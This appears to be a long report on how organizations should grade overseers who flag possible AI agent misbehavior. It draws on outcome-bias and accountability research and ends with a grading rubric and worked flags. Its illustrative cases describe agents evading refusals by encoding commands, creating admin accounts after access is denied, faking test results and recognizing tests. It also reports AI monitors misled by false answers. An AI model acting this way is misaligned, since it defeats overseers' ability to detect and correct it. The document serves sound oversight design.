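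Hindsight bias changes how likely a grader thinks the result was beforehand, while outcome bias can change the grader's evaluation of the flag even if that probability stays the same. Suppose a transcript gave a monitor good reason to think there was a 30% chance of misbehavior, and investigators then found an innocent explanation. A grader with hindsight bias thinks the monitor should have put the chance at 5%. A grader with outcome bias accepts the 30% but still grades the flag lower than an identical one that investigators confirmed.

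Hindsight bias and outcome bias can affect the same grade, but they need different remedies. If the monitor writes down the 30% estimate and the reasons for it before the investigation, the grader can check a hindsight estimate against that record. The record will not remove outcome bias. Participants in the surgery experiments could see the 8% figure, and the result still changed their ratings.

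Baron and Hershey suggest several causes. People may apply the rule that bad results come from bad decisions, which is usually sensible, to cases where it doesn't hold. Some participants treated luck as a lasting personal trait, and one praised a physician for having "good luck with his decisions". A result may also draw attention to the arguments that fit it, so that after a death the risk of surgery seems more important. The second study found signs of this when physicians decided on surgery, but not when patients did or when the decision concerned a diagnostic test.

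### Judges who pay for their judgments

People might judge more carefully when money is at stake than when they fill in a questionnaire. Brownback and Kuhn (2019), in *Understanding Outcome Bias*, tested this with 266 students, split into principals and agents. A principal won $6 if a six-sided die landed on one of her winning numbers. She started with one number, and the agent could buy her up to four more with his own money, at 50 cents each. She saw exactly how many he had bought and could then fine him up to $4, paying 25 cents for each dollar of the fine.

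Once a principal knows how many numbers an agent bought, he learns nothing more about the agent from the die roll. Even so, principals who saw the roll before setting the fine fined winning agents $0.67 less than losing ones. Each extra number an agent bought lowered his fine by only $0.36, so winning reduced it almost as much as buying two more numbers.

Other principals had to choose the fine before seeing the roll. Each extra number then lowered the fine by $0.57, 58% more than when principals saw the roll first. The difference is only marginally significant (p = 0.08), so its size is uncertain, but it suggests that attending to luck makes principals attend less to effort. This matters because fines affected what agents did next. A $1 fine raised an agent's next purchase by 0.12 numbers on average if he had bought fewer than four, but lowered it by about 0.2 if he had bought all four.

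Brownback and Kuhn then let principals choose whether to see the roll before setting the fine. A principal who knew about her own bias would have declined. About 90% looked when it was free, and 30% looked even when they had to pay 25 cents. Having the choice did not make the fines fairer, since each extra number now lowered the fine by only $0.07. An employer who lets graders choose whether to see the verdict should expect most of them to look.

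Agents understood the bias better than principals did. When agents controlled whether the principal saw the roll, they revealed 85% of wins but only 46% of losses, and 64% paid to reveal a win when there was a charge. Revealing a win lowered the fine by about $0.44. Overseers can similarly announce each confirmed finding and not mention false alarms, so an employer has a reason to control when managers learn verdicts.

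The other remedy was to use independent judges. Brownback and Kuhn recruited 99 people online who had no stake in the die and paid from their own small budget to fine agents. Good luck lowered the fines by $0.28, and each extra number an agent bought lowered them by $0.20. Relative to how much agents' effort varied, luck mattered as much to these judges as it did to principals. The exception was judges who could choose whether to see the roll. They did not base their fines on it, although most of them looked when it was free. Brownback and Kuhn do not establish why.

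Using independent evaluators did not remove the bias, because it did not depend on the disappointment of losing $6. In a further test, 100 outsiders saw one round and guessed how many numbers the agent had bought on average over all 13 rounds, with $1 for a close guess. Their guesses were 0.16 numbers higher after a win, even though they could see what the agent had bought in that round, so luck had changed their opinion of the agent's character. A grader from another department, who has no reason to resent a wasted investigation, may still think the overseer is careless after a flag is refuted.

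Setting expectations in advance does not reliably prevent this distortion either. *Good decision vs. good results* (2020) reports three experiments in which people evaluated and paid an agent who invested for them. The participants knew exactly how the agent had invested, but random returns still strongly affected both the evaluations and the payments, even when participants had told the agent beforehand how much they wanted invested. An overseer who follows a published flagging threshold could likewise be rated lower or paid less when a flag that meets it proves wrong.

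### Bonuses that favor the worse choice

Flagging a weak suspicion is a good choice that usually turns out slightly worse than not flagging it, but occasionally turns out much better. Rewarding luck is therefore worse than unfair, because it usually penalizes overseers for raising such flags.

Loewenfeld (2024), in *Essays on correlation-sensitivity in economic decision-making*, built an experiment around such choices. An agent picks one of two lotteries for a principal, who then decides whether he gets a €10 bonus or another agent does. Three states are equally likely:

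| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Better lottery** | 11 | 6 | 1 |
| **Worse lottery** | 0 | 10 | 5 |

The better lottery pays 11, 6 or 1 and the worse one pays 10, 5 or 0, so anyone who prefers more money should want the better one. But the worse lottery pays more in two of the three states, so a principal who rewards whichever choice paid more will reward choosing the worse lottery two-thirds of the time.

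In Loewenfeld's model, a principal puts a weight λ on the comparison of results and 1 − λ on the comparison of what the choices were worth beforehand. She approves of a choice when

λ × (its result − the result of the alternative) + (1 − λ) × (its expected value − that of the alternative) > 0

Here the better lottery is worth 1 more on average but pays 4 less in states 2 and 3. If the principal values money in proportion to its amount, she approves of the better lottery in those states only if −4λ + (1 − λ) is positive, so λ must be below 0.2.

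The experiment confirmed the prediction. When the worse lottery usually paid more, principals who knew the results were, on average, more likely to reward an agent for choosing it. Among principals whose bonuses favored one lottery over the other, 71% favored the worse one, although they chose the better one for themselves. When principals had to commit to their bonuses before knowing the result, they strongly favored the better lottery.

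Loewenfeld estimated λ at 0.59 for a representative principal, but roughly two-thirds of principals judged entirely by results and most of the others ignored them. Principals who did worse on a test of reflective thinking, or who answered faster, tended to rely more on results.

The same formula applies to a flag. Suppose, as before, that a wasted check is a loss of 1 and a miss is a loss of 19, so the organization wants to hear about every suspicion above 5%. At a 10% chance of misbehavior, flagging is better than silence by 0.1 × 19 − 0.9 × 1 = 1 on average. Nine times out of ten, though, the flag leads to a wasted check, and silence would have been better by 1. After such a false alarm, a manager approves of the flag only if −λ + (1 − λ) is positive, which requires λ < 0.5. With Loewenfeld's estimate of 0.59, the manager would disapprove.

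An overseer who wants that manager's approval should stay silent unless the chance of misbehavior is above about 12%. If the manager judges entirely by results, the threshold rises to 50%, the same as under equal rewards and deductions. The 59% figure comes from laboratory lotteries and may be quite different for managers reading flags. But a moderate outcome bias mainly discourages weak flags that are still worth raising.

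It is less clear whether overseers would respond to this bias. Most agents in Loewenfeld's experiment expected the bonuses to favor the worse lottery when that lottery usually paid more, and they slightly overestimated the principals' bias. But most still chose the better lottery. Economics students and those who did well on the test of reflective thinking were more likely to choose the lottery they expected to earn them a larger bonus. The experiment matched agents with principals for single decisions, whereas an overseer may report to the same manager for years and has time to learn what she rewards.

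Evidence from professional sport suggests that even people who evaluate performance for a living are swayed by results. In football, Gauriot and Page (2019) studied shots that hit the goalpost, where a small deflection decides whether the ball goes in. A lucky goal improved the player's ratings and the manager's treatment of the player. In basketball, Lefgren, Platt and Price found that coaches were more likely to change their strategy after a loss, even one too narrow to be very informative. Coaches have strong reasons to judge well and get frequent feedback, so experience and high stakes probably don't remove the bias by themselves.

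### When the result is real evidence

The experiments tell participants what the decision maker knew, which evaluators usually don't know. Baron and Hershey call this knowledge *actor information*. A judge who lacks it can reasonably learn from the result. They discuss an earlier study in which nurses read about a colleague who left a bed rail down, after which the patient either fell or did not. A fall might reveal that the patient had been restless, which the colleague could have noticed, so it could be sensible to blame her more after a fall.

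Economists have a general rule for such cases, the *informativeness principle*, from Bengt Holmström's 1979 work on contracts. A performance measure should affect pay only if it adds information about what the worker did beyond what the employer's other measures provide. Paying for a measure that adds none makes pay more random. Brownback and Kuhn draw on the same work to argue that paying for results when effort is visible weakens the incentive to work hard.

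Suppose half of a company's flags come from careful monitors and half from careless ones who flag every base64 string. Investigators confirm 50% of the careful monitors' flags and 10% of the careless monitors' flags. A grader who knows only the verdict should use it, because the chance that a flag came from a careful monitor is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1), or 83%, if investigators confirmed it and 0.5/(0.5 + 0.9), or 36%, if they refuted it.

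Now give the grader the transcript and everything else the monitor could see, and suppose that this evidence implied a 30% chance of misbehavior. The chance is the same whoever raised the flag, so investigators would confirm 30% of careful flags on this transcript and 30% of careless ones. In general, the verdict adds nothing about the monitor's care when

P(confirmed | careful monitor, record) = P(confirmed | careless monitor, record)

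The grader can still tell the monitors apart by reading what each wrote. One monitor quotes the refusal and the encoded command that followed it, while the other mentions only base64.

This condition fails when the overseer knew something that is missing from the record. A red-teamer may have watched an agent hesitate in a live session that nobody logged, or have run a test 20 times and reported only the one run that looked bad. In the first case, a confirmation supports her account. In the second, a failure to reproduce the behavior suggests that she left out runs that looked fine, although an agent that recognizes tests could produce the same failure. The grader has a similar problem when a flag comes without reasons. Baron and Hershey add that results deserve more weight when decision makers have a motive to mislead their evaluators about what they knew, and overseers have that motive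 when their pay depends on the grade.

An investigation can also show that the overseer missed or omitted something, such as a line in the agent's instructions that authorized the flagged upload. That should lower the grade because the overseer could have read the line, whereas a private message that the overseer could not open should not. The grader therefore needs to know what evidence was available, but not the verdict. The employer can pass on newly found evidence that the overseer had access to and withhold the rest. The grader may still be able to guess the verdict, since a line authorizing the upload is a strong clue.

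Past results also help set the standard for good evidence. A new result is a reason to change the standard for later flags, but not to lower the grade of a flag that met the standard when it was raised.

Knowing an investigation's result helps a grader most when there is little record of what the overseer saw and why they raised the flag. The result helps much less in grading a single flag if live sessions and test runs are logged and overseers write down their reasons before the investigation starts. A grader may still be unable to tell how suspicious a transcript was, and the results of many past investigations can help with that.

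### AI graders and known answers

An employer might have an AI model grade the flags, hoping to avoid human bias. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) tested something similar in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*. They collected 237 step-by-step solutions to difficult physics questions from three AI models, and established which solutions contained errors and where. Eight models then looked for errors, with and without being shown the correct final answer. One of the eight had also written a third of the solutions.

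When these monitors knew the correct answer, their balanced accuracy, which averages the share of flawed solutions they flagged and the share of sound ones they passed, rose from 64% to 80%. But the improvement in catching errors came from solutions with a wrong final answer, where comparing the two answers is enough to show that something went wrong. In the 24 solutions that reached the right answer despite an error, knowing the answer didn't help monitors catch the error. Their catch rate fell by about 8 percentage points, but that drop could be chance, so the study doesn't show that knowing the answer makes monitors overlook bad reasoning.

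A second experiment, by Yeadon and colleagues, gives firmer evidence. They took 82 solutions that ended in a wrong answer and told seven of the monitors that this answer was known to be correct. The monitors flagged these solutions 66 percentage points less often than when they had the true answer, and 39 points less often than when they had no answer. In 177 cases, a monitor working without an answer found the exact step where the reasoning first failed. In 98 of those cases, the monitor passed the solution as free of errors when given the false answer.

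Monitors also flagged sound solutions 58 percentage points more often when Yeadon and colleagues paired them with a false "correct" answer that contradicted them. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, the monitors blamed a correct intermediate step. False answers misled stronger models too. Claude Fable 5, the best monitor when no answer was provided, flagged 83% of the flawed solutions without an answer but only 19% when given a false answer that agreed with them.

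Unlike luck, a correct answer carries information about the reasoning that led to it, so a monitor can reasonably trust an answer described as certain. Nobody in this study graded flags, but the invented errors are still a warning for employers who ask graders to explain their grades. A model that knows investigators refuted a flag may find a fault in the overseer's reasoning that it would not otherwise have seen, and its explanation could look convincing.

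### Remedies

The best-supported remedy is to grade the flag before the grader knows the result, so that the result cannot affect the grade. Loewenfeld's principals stopped rewarding the worse lottery when they had to decide before seeing the result, and Brownback and Kuhn's principals responded more to effort. The employer has to impose this order, because most people will look at the result first if given the choice.

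The early grade should also stand after the result is known. Yeadon and colleagues had monitors judge each solution without the answer, then showed them the correct answer and let them revise. When a solution reached the right answer through an error, monitors withdrew correct flags 19 percentage points more often after seeing the answer than after simply being asked to reconsider. An employer can allow corrections for new evidence that the overseer had access to, but allowing revisions for any reason would let the result influence the grade.

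Grading a flag before the result is known is harder when investigators settle a serious flag within the hour or when everyone in the office hears the result. Someone who did not follow the case can then grade a copy of the record that ends when the flag was raised. It matters more that this person doesn't know the result than that they are independent of the people involved.

A grader who already knows the result can at least consider the overseer's reasons before evaluating the flag. Aiyer and colleagues cite work by Sezer and others (2016), who reduced outcome bias by drawing people's attention to the decision maker's intentions before asking for an evaluation. Baron and Hershey similarly recommend reviewing a bad result from the decision maker's viewpoint at the time, though they did not test this. Loewenfeld has since tried showing principals a summary of their bonuses and the incentives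 these created, then inviting the principals to revise them. This was part of a larger experiment, *Outcome Bias and risk taking in a principal agent setting 3* (2025), whose registry entry lists it as completed but gives no results.

Comparing decisions side by side has weaker support. A grader could put a refuted flag next to a confirmed one with similar evidence and ask whether anything but the verdict justifies a different grade. Brownback and Kuhn cite an experiment by Blount (1995) in which results mattered less when people could compare one person's intentions with another's. The surgery studies also hint at a benefit, though a limited one. Students who saw both versions of the heart case still rated the physician's decision 0.90 points lower when the patient died than when the surgery succeeded. The gap was 1.36 points among people who saw only one version, but these were different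 groups of people, studied 35 years apart.

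## Whether to hold overseers to account for reasoning or for results

Grading a flag before the grader knows the verdict makes the grade fairer, but it won't necessarily make the overseer better at spotting misbehavior. That depends on how people work when they expect to be judged on their reasoning rather than their results. Psychologists call it *process accountability* when people have to justify how they reached a judgment, and *outcome accountability* when they have to answer for whether it proved right. Researchers long considered process accountability better, but more recent evidence is much less favorable to it.

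### What each kind asks of an overseer

Under process accountability, a monitor who flags a transcript writes down what he saw, which innocent explanations he considered and why they seemed too weak. Once a week, his supervisor picks a few transcripts the monitor has read, including some he didn't flag, and asks how he judged them, but nobody asks whether investigators upheld his flags.

Under outcome accountability, nobody asks how he reads transcripts. He can follow hunches, skip the parts he finds uninformative or write his own search script. At the end of the month, his supervisor checks how many of his flags investigators confirmed and whether anyone has found misbehavior in transcripts he didn't flag.

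A supervisor can question the monitor's reasoning about any transcript, but she can judge his results only where somebody has established the truth. Nobody will ever do that for most of the transcripts he let pass.

### Why psychologists favored process accountability

Lerner and Tetlock reviewed the research on accountability in *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (1999). Having to answer to others does not always improve judgment. According to Sluga's dissertation, *Hour of Judgment*, it helps most when people know before they see the evidence that they will have to justify themselves, and when they don't know what their audience wants to hear. People who know their audience's opinion tend to drift toward it, and those who find out only after taking a position that they must explain it tend to defend it.

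Tetlock and Kim tested whether it matters when people learn that they must justify their judgments in *Accountability and Judgment Processes in a Personality Prediction Task*. Participants read how other people had answered a personality test and then predicted those people's behavior. Participants who knew from the start that they would have to justify their predictions were more accurate, and more appropriately confident, than those who learned this only after reading the answers and those who never had to justify anything. An employer who wants this benefit should tell overseers in advance that she may ask them to explain their judgment of any transcript. If she asks only about flags, and only after they cause trouble, overseers will probably just defend them.

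Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996) compared accountability for reasoning with accountability for results. Participants estimated probabilities about other people's attitudes. Some expected to explain how they made their judgments, while others competed for a cash prize for the five most accurate participants. In one experiment, expecting to explain made people better calibrated, meaning that the things they called 70% likely were true closer to 70% of the time. In another, it made them better at telling true cases from false ones. Accountability for results mostly added noise to the estimates.

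Sluga points out that the study's prize for the top five encourages risky guesses, because an extreme guess that happens to be right beats a sensible one. An employer who gave a quarterly prize to the overseer with the best record would create the same problem. Sluga also notes that Siegel-Jacobs and Yates excluded a comparatively large number of people from the outcome group for failing a check on whether they had taken in the instructions, which may have biased the comparison.

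There are more general reasons to doubt the early experiments. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, argue that laboratories have usually tested an unrealistic kind of process accountability. Participants did not know what their evaluators considered a good procedure, so they had to prepare for any objection. This encourages careful thought, whereas an employee with a rule book can simply follow it.

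Patil and colleagues also suspect that the experiments showed the process group more respect. People in that group typically expected an interview about their thinking, while many in the outcome group were only offered a bonus for being right. Feeling respected may explain some of the process group's better work. If so, a supervisor will get more from asking an overseer to help her understand a flag than from demanding that he defend it.

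### Tasks where the signs interact

Process accountability seems to help with only some kinds of judgment. In *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (2011), de Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga compared process and outcome accountability in three studies. In one task, which Sluga later reused, participants predicted the popularity of phones for elderly people from their color, size, shape and keypad layout, and saw the correct answer after each prediction. Some participants expected to be evaluated on how well they could justify a prediction, and others on how accurate their predictions were.

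Process accountability made people more accurate at *elemental* tasks, where each feature adds or subtracts a fixed amount, so people can work out what each one is worth and sum them. It gave no advantage in *configural* tasks, where the effect of one feature depends on the others. De Langhe and colleagues argue that having to justify a judgment improves how people deliberately weigh separate cues, but doesn't improve how they remember similar cases, which is largely how they handle configural tasks.

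Even the advantage in elemental tasks may be small. When Sluga repeated the phone experiment at the same university, the effect went in the same direction but was about half as large, and the data were consistent with no effect. Across the dissertation's experiments, the differences were small and just as likely to favor outcome accountability. In one experiment, where participants had to combine reliable historical information with feedback on their own accuracy, those who answered for results did slightly better.

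Adding a duty to explain may not change people's judgments much either. In another pair of experiments, 144 and 110 participants learned to estimate how poisonous pictured bugs were from their legs, antennae, wings and spots. Everyone saw the right answer after each bug and earned money for accuracy. Some participants also had to explain 20 of their 250 estimates in writing, clearly enough for another person to reproduce them. The effects of the features multiplied in the first experiment and added up in the second. Explaining did not make people more accurate or change how they combined the features in either experiment. It only made them slightly less confident immediately afterwards.

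The people who wrote better explanations in those experiments were no better at the task. A grader who sees only an overseer's write-up may therefore give credit for a clear explanation to someone who is bad at spotting misbehavior. But the participants were beginners describing bugs, and they mostly mentioned superficial features. An experienced monitor's reasons may well be a better guide to their skill.

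### The forecasting tournament

The main evidence against judging reasoning alone comes from a multi-year forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) studied the tournament's fourth year, which ran from August 2014 to June 2015. In the main experiment, 1,850 participants gave probabilities for up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date, and could revise their forecasts until each question was settled.

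Chang and colleagues randomly assigned the participants to answer for their process, their results or both. They also assigned about a third to work alone and the rest in teams. Everyone first took the same 90-minute course, which taught them, among other things, to look up how often similar events had happened and to review their mistakes.

The outcome group received accuracy scores, called Brier scores, as questions were settled. For a question with two possible answers, the score is

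2 × (*p* − *o*)²

where *p* is the probability given to an event, and *o* is 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 2. Someone who gives 75% to an event that happens scores 0.125.

The process group received monthly scores for how they worked. Half of the score came from trained raters, who judged how useful a forecaster's written explanations were and how well they applied what the course taught. About 11 raters read each explanation, without seeing the forecaster's name or probability. The other half measured habits that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as revising forecasts often and linking to sources. Chang and colleagues assured this group that bad luck would not lower their scores. The hybrid group's scores weighted process and accuracy equally.

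| Forecasters answered for | Error of the group's average forecast | Readings of an explanation that changed the reader's forecast | Solo forecasters who stayed to the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | 0.330 | 10.6% | 78% |
| Both | 0.297 | 9.9% | 82% |
| Results | 0.277 | 8.2% | 86% |

The outcome group was the most accurate, but not by much. On a two-answer question, a score of 0.277 corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 63%, and 0.330 to giving it about 59%. Individual forecasters differed even less than the group averages did. Those in the process group scored 0.018 worse than those in the outcome group, with no reliable difference on another measure of error. Individuals in the hybrid group were as accurate as those in the outcome group.

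Individuals in the process and outcome groups were about equally accurate on questions that came up early in the season, but those in the outcome group were more accurate on later ones. A laboratory session of an hour or two would have been too short to show this difference. Chang and colleagues suggest that people who answer for results are freer to try different strategies and keep what works, while people who answer for their process stay close to the recommended methods.

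In all three groups, forecasters who reported using the recommended methods more often were more accurate. Yet the process group, which had the strongest incentive to use them, did worst. Perhaps the methods help less when people use them because they are being evaluated on it, since a forecaster can add links to an explanation without learning anything from them.

Process accountability did help people share what they knew. The raters were also forecasters and could revise their own forecasts after reading an explanation. About 85% of their revisions were improvements, whichever group the explanation came from. For every 1,000 readings, the process group's explanations led to about 90 improved forecasts, the hybrid group's to 84 and the outcome group's to 70.

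Chang and colleagues also report a group that was held accountable for neither reasoning nor results and scored much worse, at 0.411. This group is a poor comparison because they recruited its forecasters separately, did not assign them at random, and gave them neither training nor feedback. The lack of training probably matters little, because untrained forecasters held accountable for results scored 0.269, about the same as trained ones. But the other differences could explain some of the gap.

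The comparison between process and outcome is much sounder, though it tested only one version of each. Better guidelines or more detailed feedback might have helped the process group. More of its solo forecasters also dropped out, which could have skewed the comparison in either direction.

### What carries over to flagging

Forecasters in the tournament eventually learned the answer to every question. Overseers mostly learn about the cases they flag, so they find out about their false alarms but seldom about the misbehavior they miss. Suppose a monitor flags anything he thinks has at least a 5% chance of being misbehavior, but misjudges two patterns. He thinks agents that delete their own log files are misbehaving 10% of the time, when the true figure is 2%. He thinks agents that rerun a failing test until it passes are misbehaving 2% of the time, when the true figure is 10%. After he has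 flagged 100 deleted log files and investigators have confirmed about two, he will realize that he was too suspicious. But he never flags the repeated tests, so he won't find out that he underestimated how often they are misbehavior.

An overseer who learns only from verdicts on flags will therefore tend to become less suspicious, even when he should become more so. An employer can try to correct this by having investigators check a random sample of the transcripts that overseers let pass, but this works poorly when misbehavior is rare. If one transcript in 1,000 is bad, investigators would have to check about 1,000 to find a single miss. Seeded cases provide the same feedback with less checking, provided that overseers learn afterwards which ones they overlooked.

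The tournament also scored forecasts in a way that few employers score flags. A forecaster who gave a 10% chance to an event that didn't happen received an excellent Brier score of 0.02. An overseer who flags a transcript with a 10% chance of misbehavior usually ends up with a false alarm on her record. The Brier score rewards forecasters for reporting what they believe, whereas pay for confirmed findings can reward overseers for keeping weak suspicions to themselves. The tournament is therefore evidence for holding people to account for the accuracy of the probabilities they state, but not for paying them per confirmed finding.

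The laboratory results on configural tasks probably do carry over, because the signs of misbehavior often interact. A checklist might give one point each for an encoded command, a recent refusal and contact with an outside server. An agent that encodes an icon and sends it to a web host would then score two points, the same as an agent that encodes a command right after the system has refused it, though the second is far more suspicious. An experienced monitor may see the difference at once because the second transcript resembles an evasion she has seen before, yet struggle to explain how she knew.

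An overseer who notices a pattern she can't fully explain may say nothing if her employer accepts only flags with a complete argument. It is less clear that having to explain would damage her ability to recognize such patterns. DeCaro and colleagues (2011) found that filming people made them worse at learning categories that are hard to put into a rule, but explaining did no such harm in the bug experiments. A sensible employer would let her give a similar past case as her reason. An investigator can check that comparison, and it is closer than a complete argument to how people make these judgments.

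Unlike the phone task, overseers' work also changes over time. New models misbehave in new ways, and an agent trying to hide has a reason to avoid whatever monitors are known to look for, so guidelines based on last year's incidents will go out of date. Chang and colleagues cite a flight-simulator experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in which pilots held accountable for results improvised better when conditions changed than pilots held accountable for their process. This is a reason to give results some weight when evaluating overseers, even though the feedback is incomplete.

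The findings on shared knowledge favor process accountability, and they may matter more for flagging than they did for forecasting. A forecast is useful without an explanation, but an investigator who receives an unexplained flag has to start from scratch. An overseer who expects to answer for her reasoning has a reason to record which step looked wrong and what she has already ruled out.

### Box-ticking and conformity

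Organizations have another reason to be wary of judging people by their process. Patil and colleagues describe how good practice can become ritual, with employees following the accepted procedure because they can point to it if something goes wrong. The same worry comes up in debates over whether to judge intelligence analysts on how rigorously they weigh evidence or on whether their predictions come true. Critics of the first approach fear that analysts will appear to follow rigorous standards while making serious errors in their estimates.

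The same thing could happen to flags. If the guidelines require at least one innocent explanation, a monitor can make his reports look complete by pasting "the user may have authorized this" into every one, without thinking any harder. Worse, he may ignore behavior that fits none of the listed categories, because nobody can blame him for missing something the guidelines don't mention.

Overseers may also adopt the preferences of whoever reads their reasons. *Do the Right Thing* describes an experiment that simulated a meeting about advertising copy. In an advertising agency, researchers tend to have supervisors who like numbers, while people in the creative department answer to colleagues who value empathy and personal judgment. Having to justify a decision can push each group further toward the way of deciding that its own side prefers. An overseer who reports to a product team might similarly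 learn to write flags the team finds reasonable and drop those it would find alarmist.

An employer can reduce this pressure by rotating the people who read overseers' reasons, so that overseers cannot write for one person's taste. She can also ask open questions, such as what would have changed the overseer's mind, which are harder to answer with a stock phrase. But looser standards do not solve the whole problem. Chang and colleagues chose not to impose a rigid procedure and told forecasters to decide for themselves which guidelines to apply, and the process group still fell behind.

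Patil and colleagues point out that judging employees only by results makes them bear the risk of events they cannot control, which can lead them to cut corners. It also gives them little reason to record how they work. If a monitor judged only by results finds a good way of spotting evasions, her colleagues may never learn it.

### The case for a hybrid

The most promising approach is to judge each flag by its reasoning and to use results only over many cases. Whether a single flag is confirmed depends too much on luck, while a long record of results can reveal an overseer who writes persuasive flags but has little skill.

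The tournament gives some support to judging overseers by their reasoning on single judgments and by their results over the whole record. Individuals in the hybrid group were held accountable for both reasoning and results, with equal weight. They were as accurate as those held accountable only for results, and their explanations were almost as persuasive as those of the group held accountable only for reasoning. But the tournament did not test a system that applies one standard to single judgments and the other to the whole record.

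Hybrids can also fail because, as Patil and colleagues warn, people with two competing goals often pursue one and neglect the other. They describe a rule in finance that avoids some of this conflict by limiting how much risk investors may take and rewarding returns within that limit. An employer could similarly require every flag to meet a minimum standard of reasoning, and then compare the results of overseers who meet it, so that lucky results could not make up for careless flags.

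The choice of result also matters, because an overseer who knows how she will be scored will consider it each time she flags something. Scoring her by the share of flags that are confirmed would discourage her from raising weak suspicions, since most of them turn out to be false alarms. If the employer instead compares her results with the probabilities she stated, weak flags don't hurt her record.

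Telling overseers how their cases turned out may not be enough. The process group in the tournament also learned how every question was settled, and still did worse than the people scored on accuracy. Results probably need some consequence, such as affecting promotion or who trains new colleagues. How much weight they should get is an open question. Chang and colleagues tried only an even split between reasoning and results, and suggest adjusting the split to the task and the people.

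How much weight an employer gives to results rather than reasoning should probably depend on how much of the truth the employer can establish. An annotator who regularly labels seeded cases produces results that are easy to interpret, so they can count for a lot. A red-teamer who can rerun a test produces results that are informative about behavior that reliably recurs, but much less informative about an agent that recognizes tests. A monitor whose flags mostly wait in a queue may have too few verdicts to use at all, so her employer would have to rely almost entirely on her reasoning.

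## Grading a single flag for soundness

To judge an overseer's reasoning, an employer needs a record of it from before anyone knew whether the flag was right. Grading then takes four steps:

1. The overseer writes down the evidence, the probability of misbehavior, how severe it would be and which innocent explanations she considered.
2. Software locks the record. She can add dated notes later but cannot change or delete anything.
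3. A grader who does not know the verdict scores the flag.
4. Investigators check the flag, either after the grader has finished or separately.

If an agent may be copying security keys, investigators should start immediately and keep what they find from the grader.

The grader also needs the transcript and anything else the overseer could see when she raised the flag. He should read this material and write down his own probability before he reads her reasons, because a persuasive account could sway his judgment. He does not need to know who she is.

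The choice of which flags to grade can also reveal the verdict. If managers only ask for grades on flags that wasted an investigator's week, the grader will soon realize that all of those flags were refuted. The employer should grade every flag or pick a random sample on the day the flags arrive.

### The rubric

A short rubric could have four items, each worth up to 2 points:

| | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
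| **Evidence** | Nothing that sets this case apart from ordinary ones | Points to a specific suspicious step | Also shows why it is suspicious, from the context or a similar past case |
| **Probability** | Missing, or three or more bands from the grader's | Two bands from the grader's | In the same band or the next one |
| **Severity** | No harm named | Names a harm that doesn't fit the behavior | Names a harm that fits |
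| **Innocent explanations** | None, or a stock phrase | Names one that fits the case | Also reports a check that was within reach |

The probability bands are below 0.1%, 0.1–1%, 1–5%, 5–20%, 20–50% and above 50%.

A flag is sound if it scores at least 1 point for evidence and the grader's own probability estimate is above the organization's threshold for that kind of harm. Pay should depend on whether the flag is sound, while the total out of 8 is better used as feedback. If the threshold is 5%, a sound flag that the grader puts at 6% earns as much as one at 60%, so the overseer has no reason to wait for a stronger case. Unsound flags earn nothing and might carry a small deduction.

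Evidence matters most because both the grader and the investigator can check it. But asking overseers to cite a specific step favors flags about misbehavior that is visible in a single step. An agent that quietly does poor work may leave no such step to quote, so the grader should also accept a comparison, for example that the agent wrote thorough tests for one customer and almost none for another.

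A stated probability lets the grader compare the flag with the threshold, and nobody can later claim that the overseer was certain. A single case can't show whether 10% was the right number, and the grader's estimate may be worse than the overseer's, so the bands are wide and a neighboring band earns full points. The points must also depend on how well the number fits the evidence, not on how high it is, or overseers will learn to inflate their estimates to something like 60%.

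The grader needs the severity to know which threshold applies, but people disagree most about severity in the most serious cases. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate AI-written responses to mental health prompts, and the psychiatrists disagreed most about responses concerning suicide and self-harm. An employer can avoid some of this disagreement by ranking the harms in advance, so that the overseer only has to pick one from a list.

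Anthropic has drafted a severity scale of this sort for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards. Reviewers score how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easy it is to discover. The sum gives a level from 0 to 4, which reviewers may raise but never lower. That rule is cautious when deciding how to respond to a jailbreak, but in a pay scheme it would let an overseer lower her own threshold by always picking the worst harm. Graders should therefore be able to correct the level in both directions.

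Asking the overseer for innocent explanations can improve her estimate and save investigators from repeating her checks. It is also the easiest item to fake, since an AI model can write a plausible explanation in seconds. She therefore earns full points only if she also did a check that was within her reach, such as searching the agent's instructions for permission.

The rubric does not score writing quality because, in the experiments with poisonous bugs, the people who explained their estimates best did not make more accurate ones.

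### Three flags

In the first flag, a monitor sees the system deny an agent access to a folder of customer records. Twenty steps later, the agent creates an administrator account and opens the folder. The monitor quotes both steps and puts the chance of misbehavior at 40%. He notes that someone may have authorized the account, but he searched the instructions and found no mention of authorization. Investigators learn that the system's owner had approved the account by phone.

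Another monitor flags a session because it ran for six hours. She writes only "Probably faking its test results, 90%". Long sessions are common on this project because the tests are slow, and nothing else in the transcript looks odd. Investigators check log files she could not see, and they find that the agent did fake its results.

The third flag reads: "Something is off here. It may be about to send our security keys somewhere. Maybe 3%." The monitor doesn't say what seemed off, and the investigation is still open.

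Suppose the organization's threshold is 5% for opening customer records without permission, 20% for faking a test result and 0.1% for sending out security keys. The grades would be:

| | Customer records | Six-hour session | Security keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Probability | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Severity | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Innocent explanations | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **8** | **2** | **3** |
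| Grader's own probability | 30% | 2% | Below 0.1% |
| Threshold | 5% | 20% | 0.1% |
| **Sound?** | **Yes** | **No** | **Not yet** |
| Verdict | Refuted | Confirmed | Open |

The flag about customer records earns the full reward even though it was wrong, much as whistleblower laws often protect people whose beliefs were reasonable but mistaken. The flag about the six-hour session earns nothing, because a reward would teach the monitor to flag long sessions. The employer should still thank her and fix the problem.

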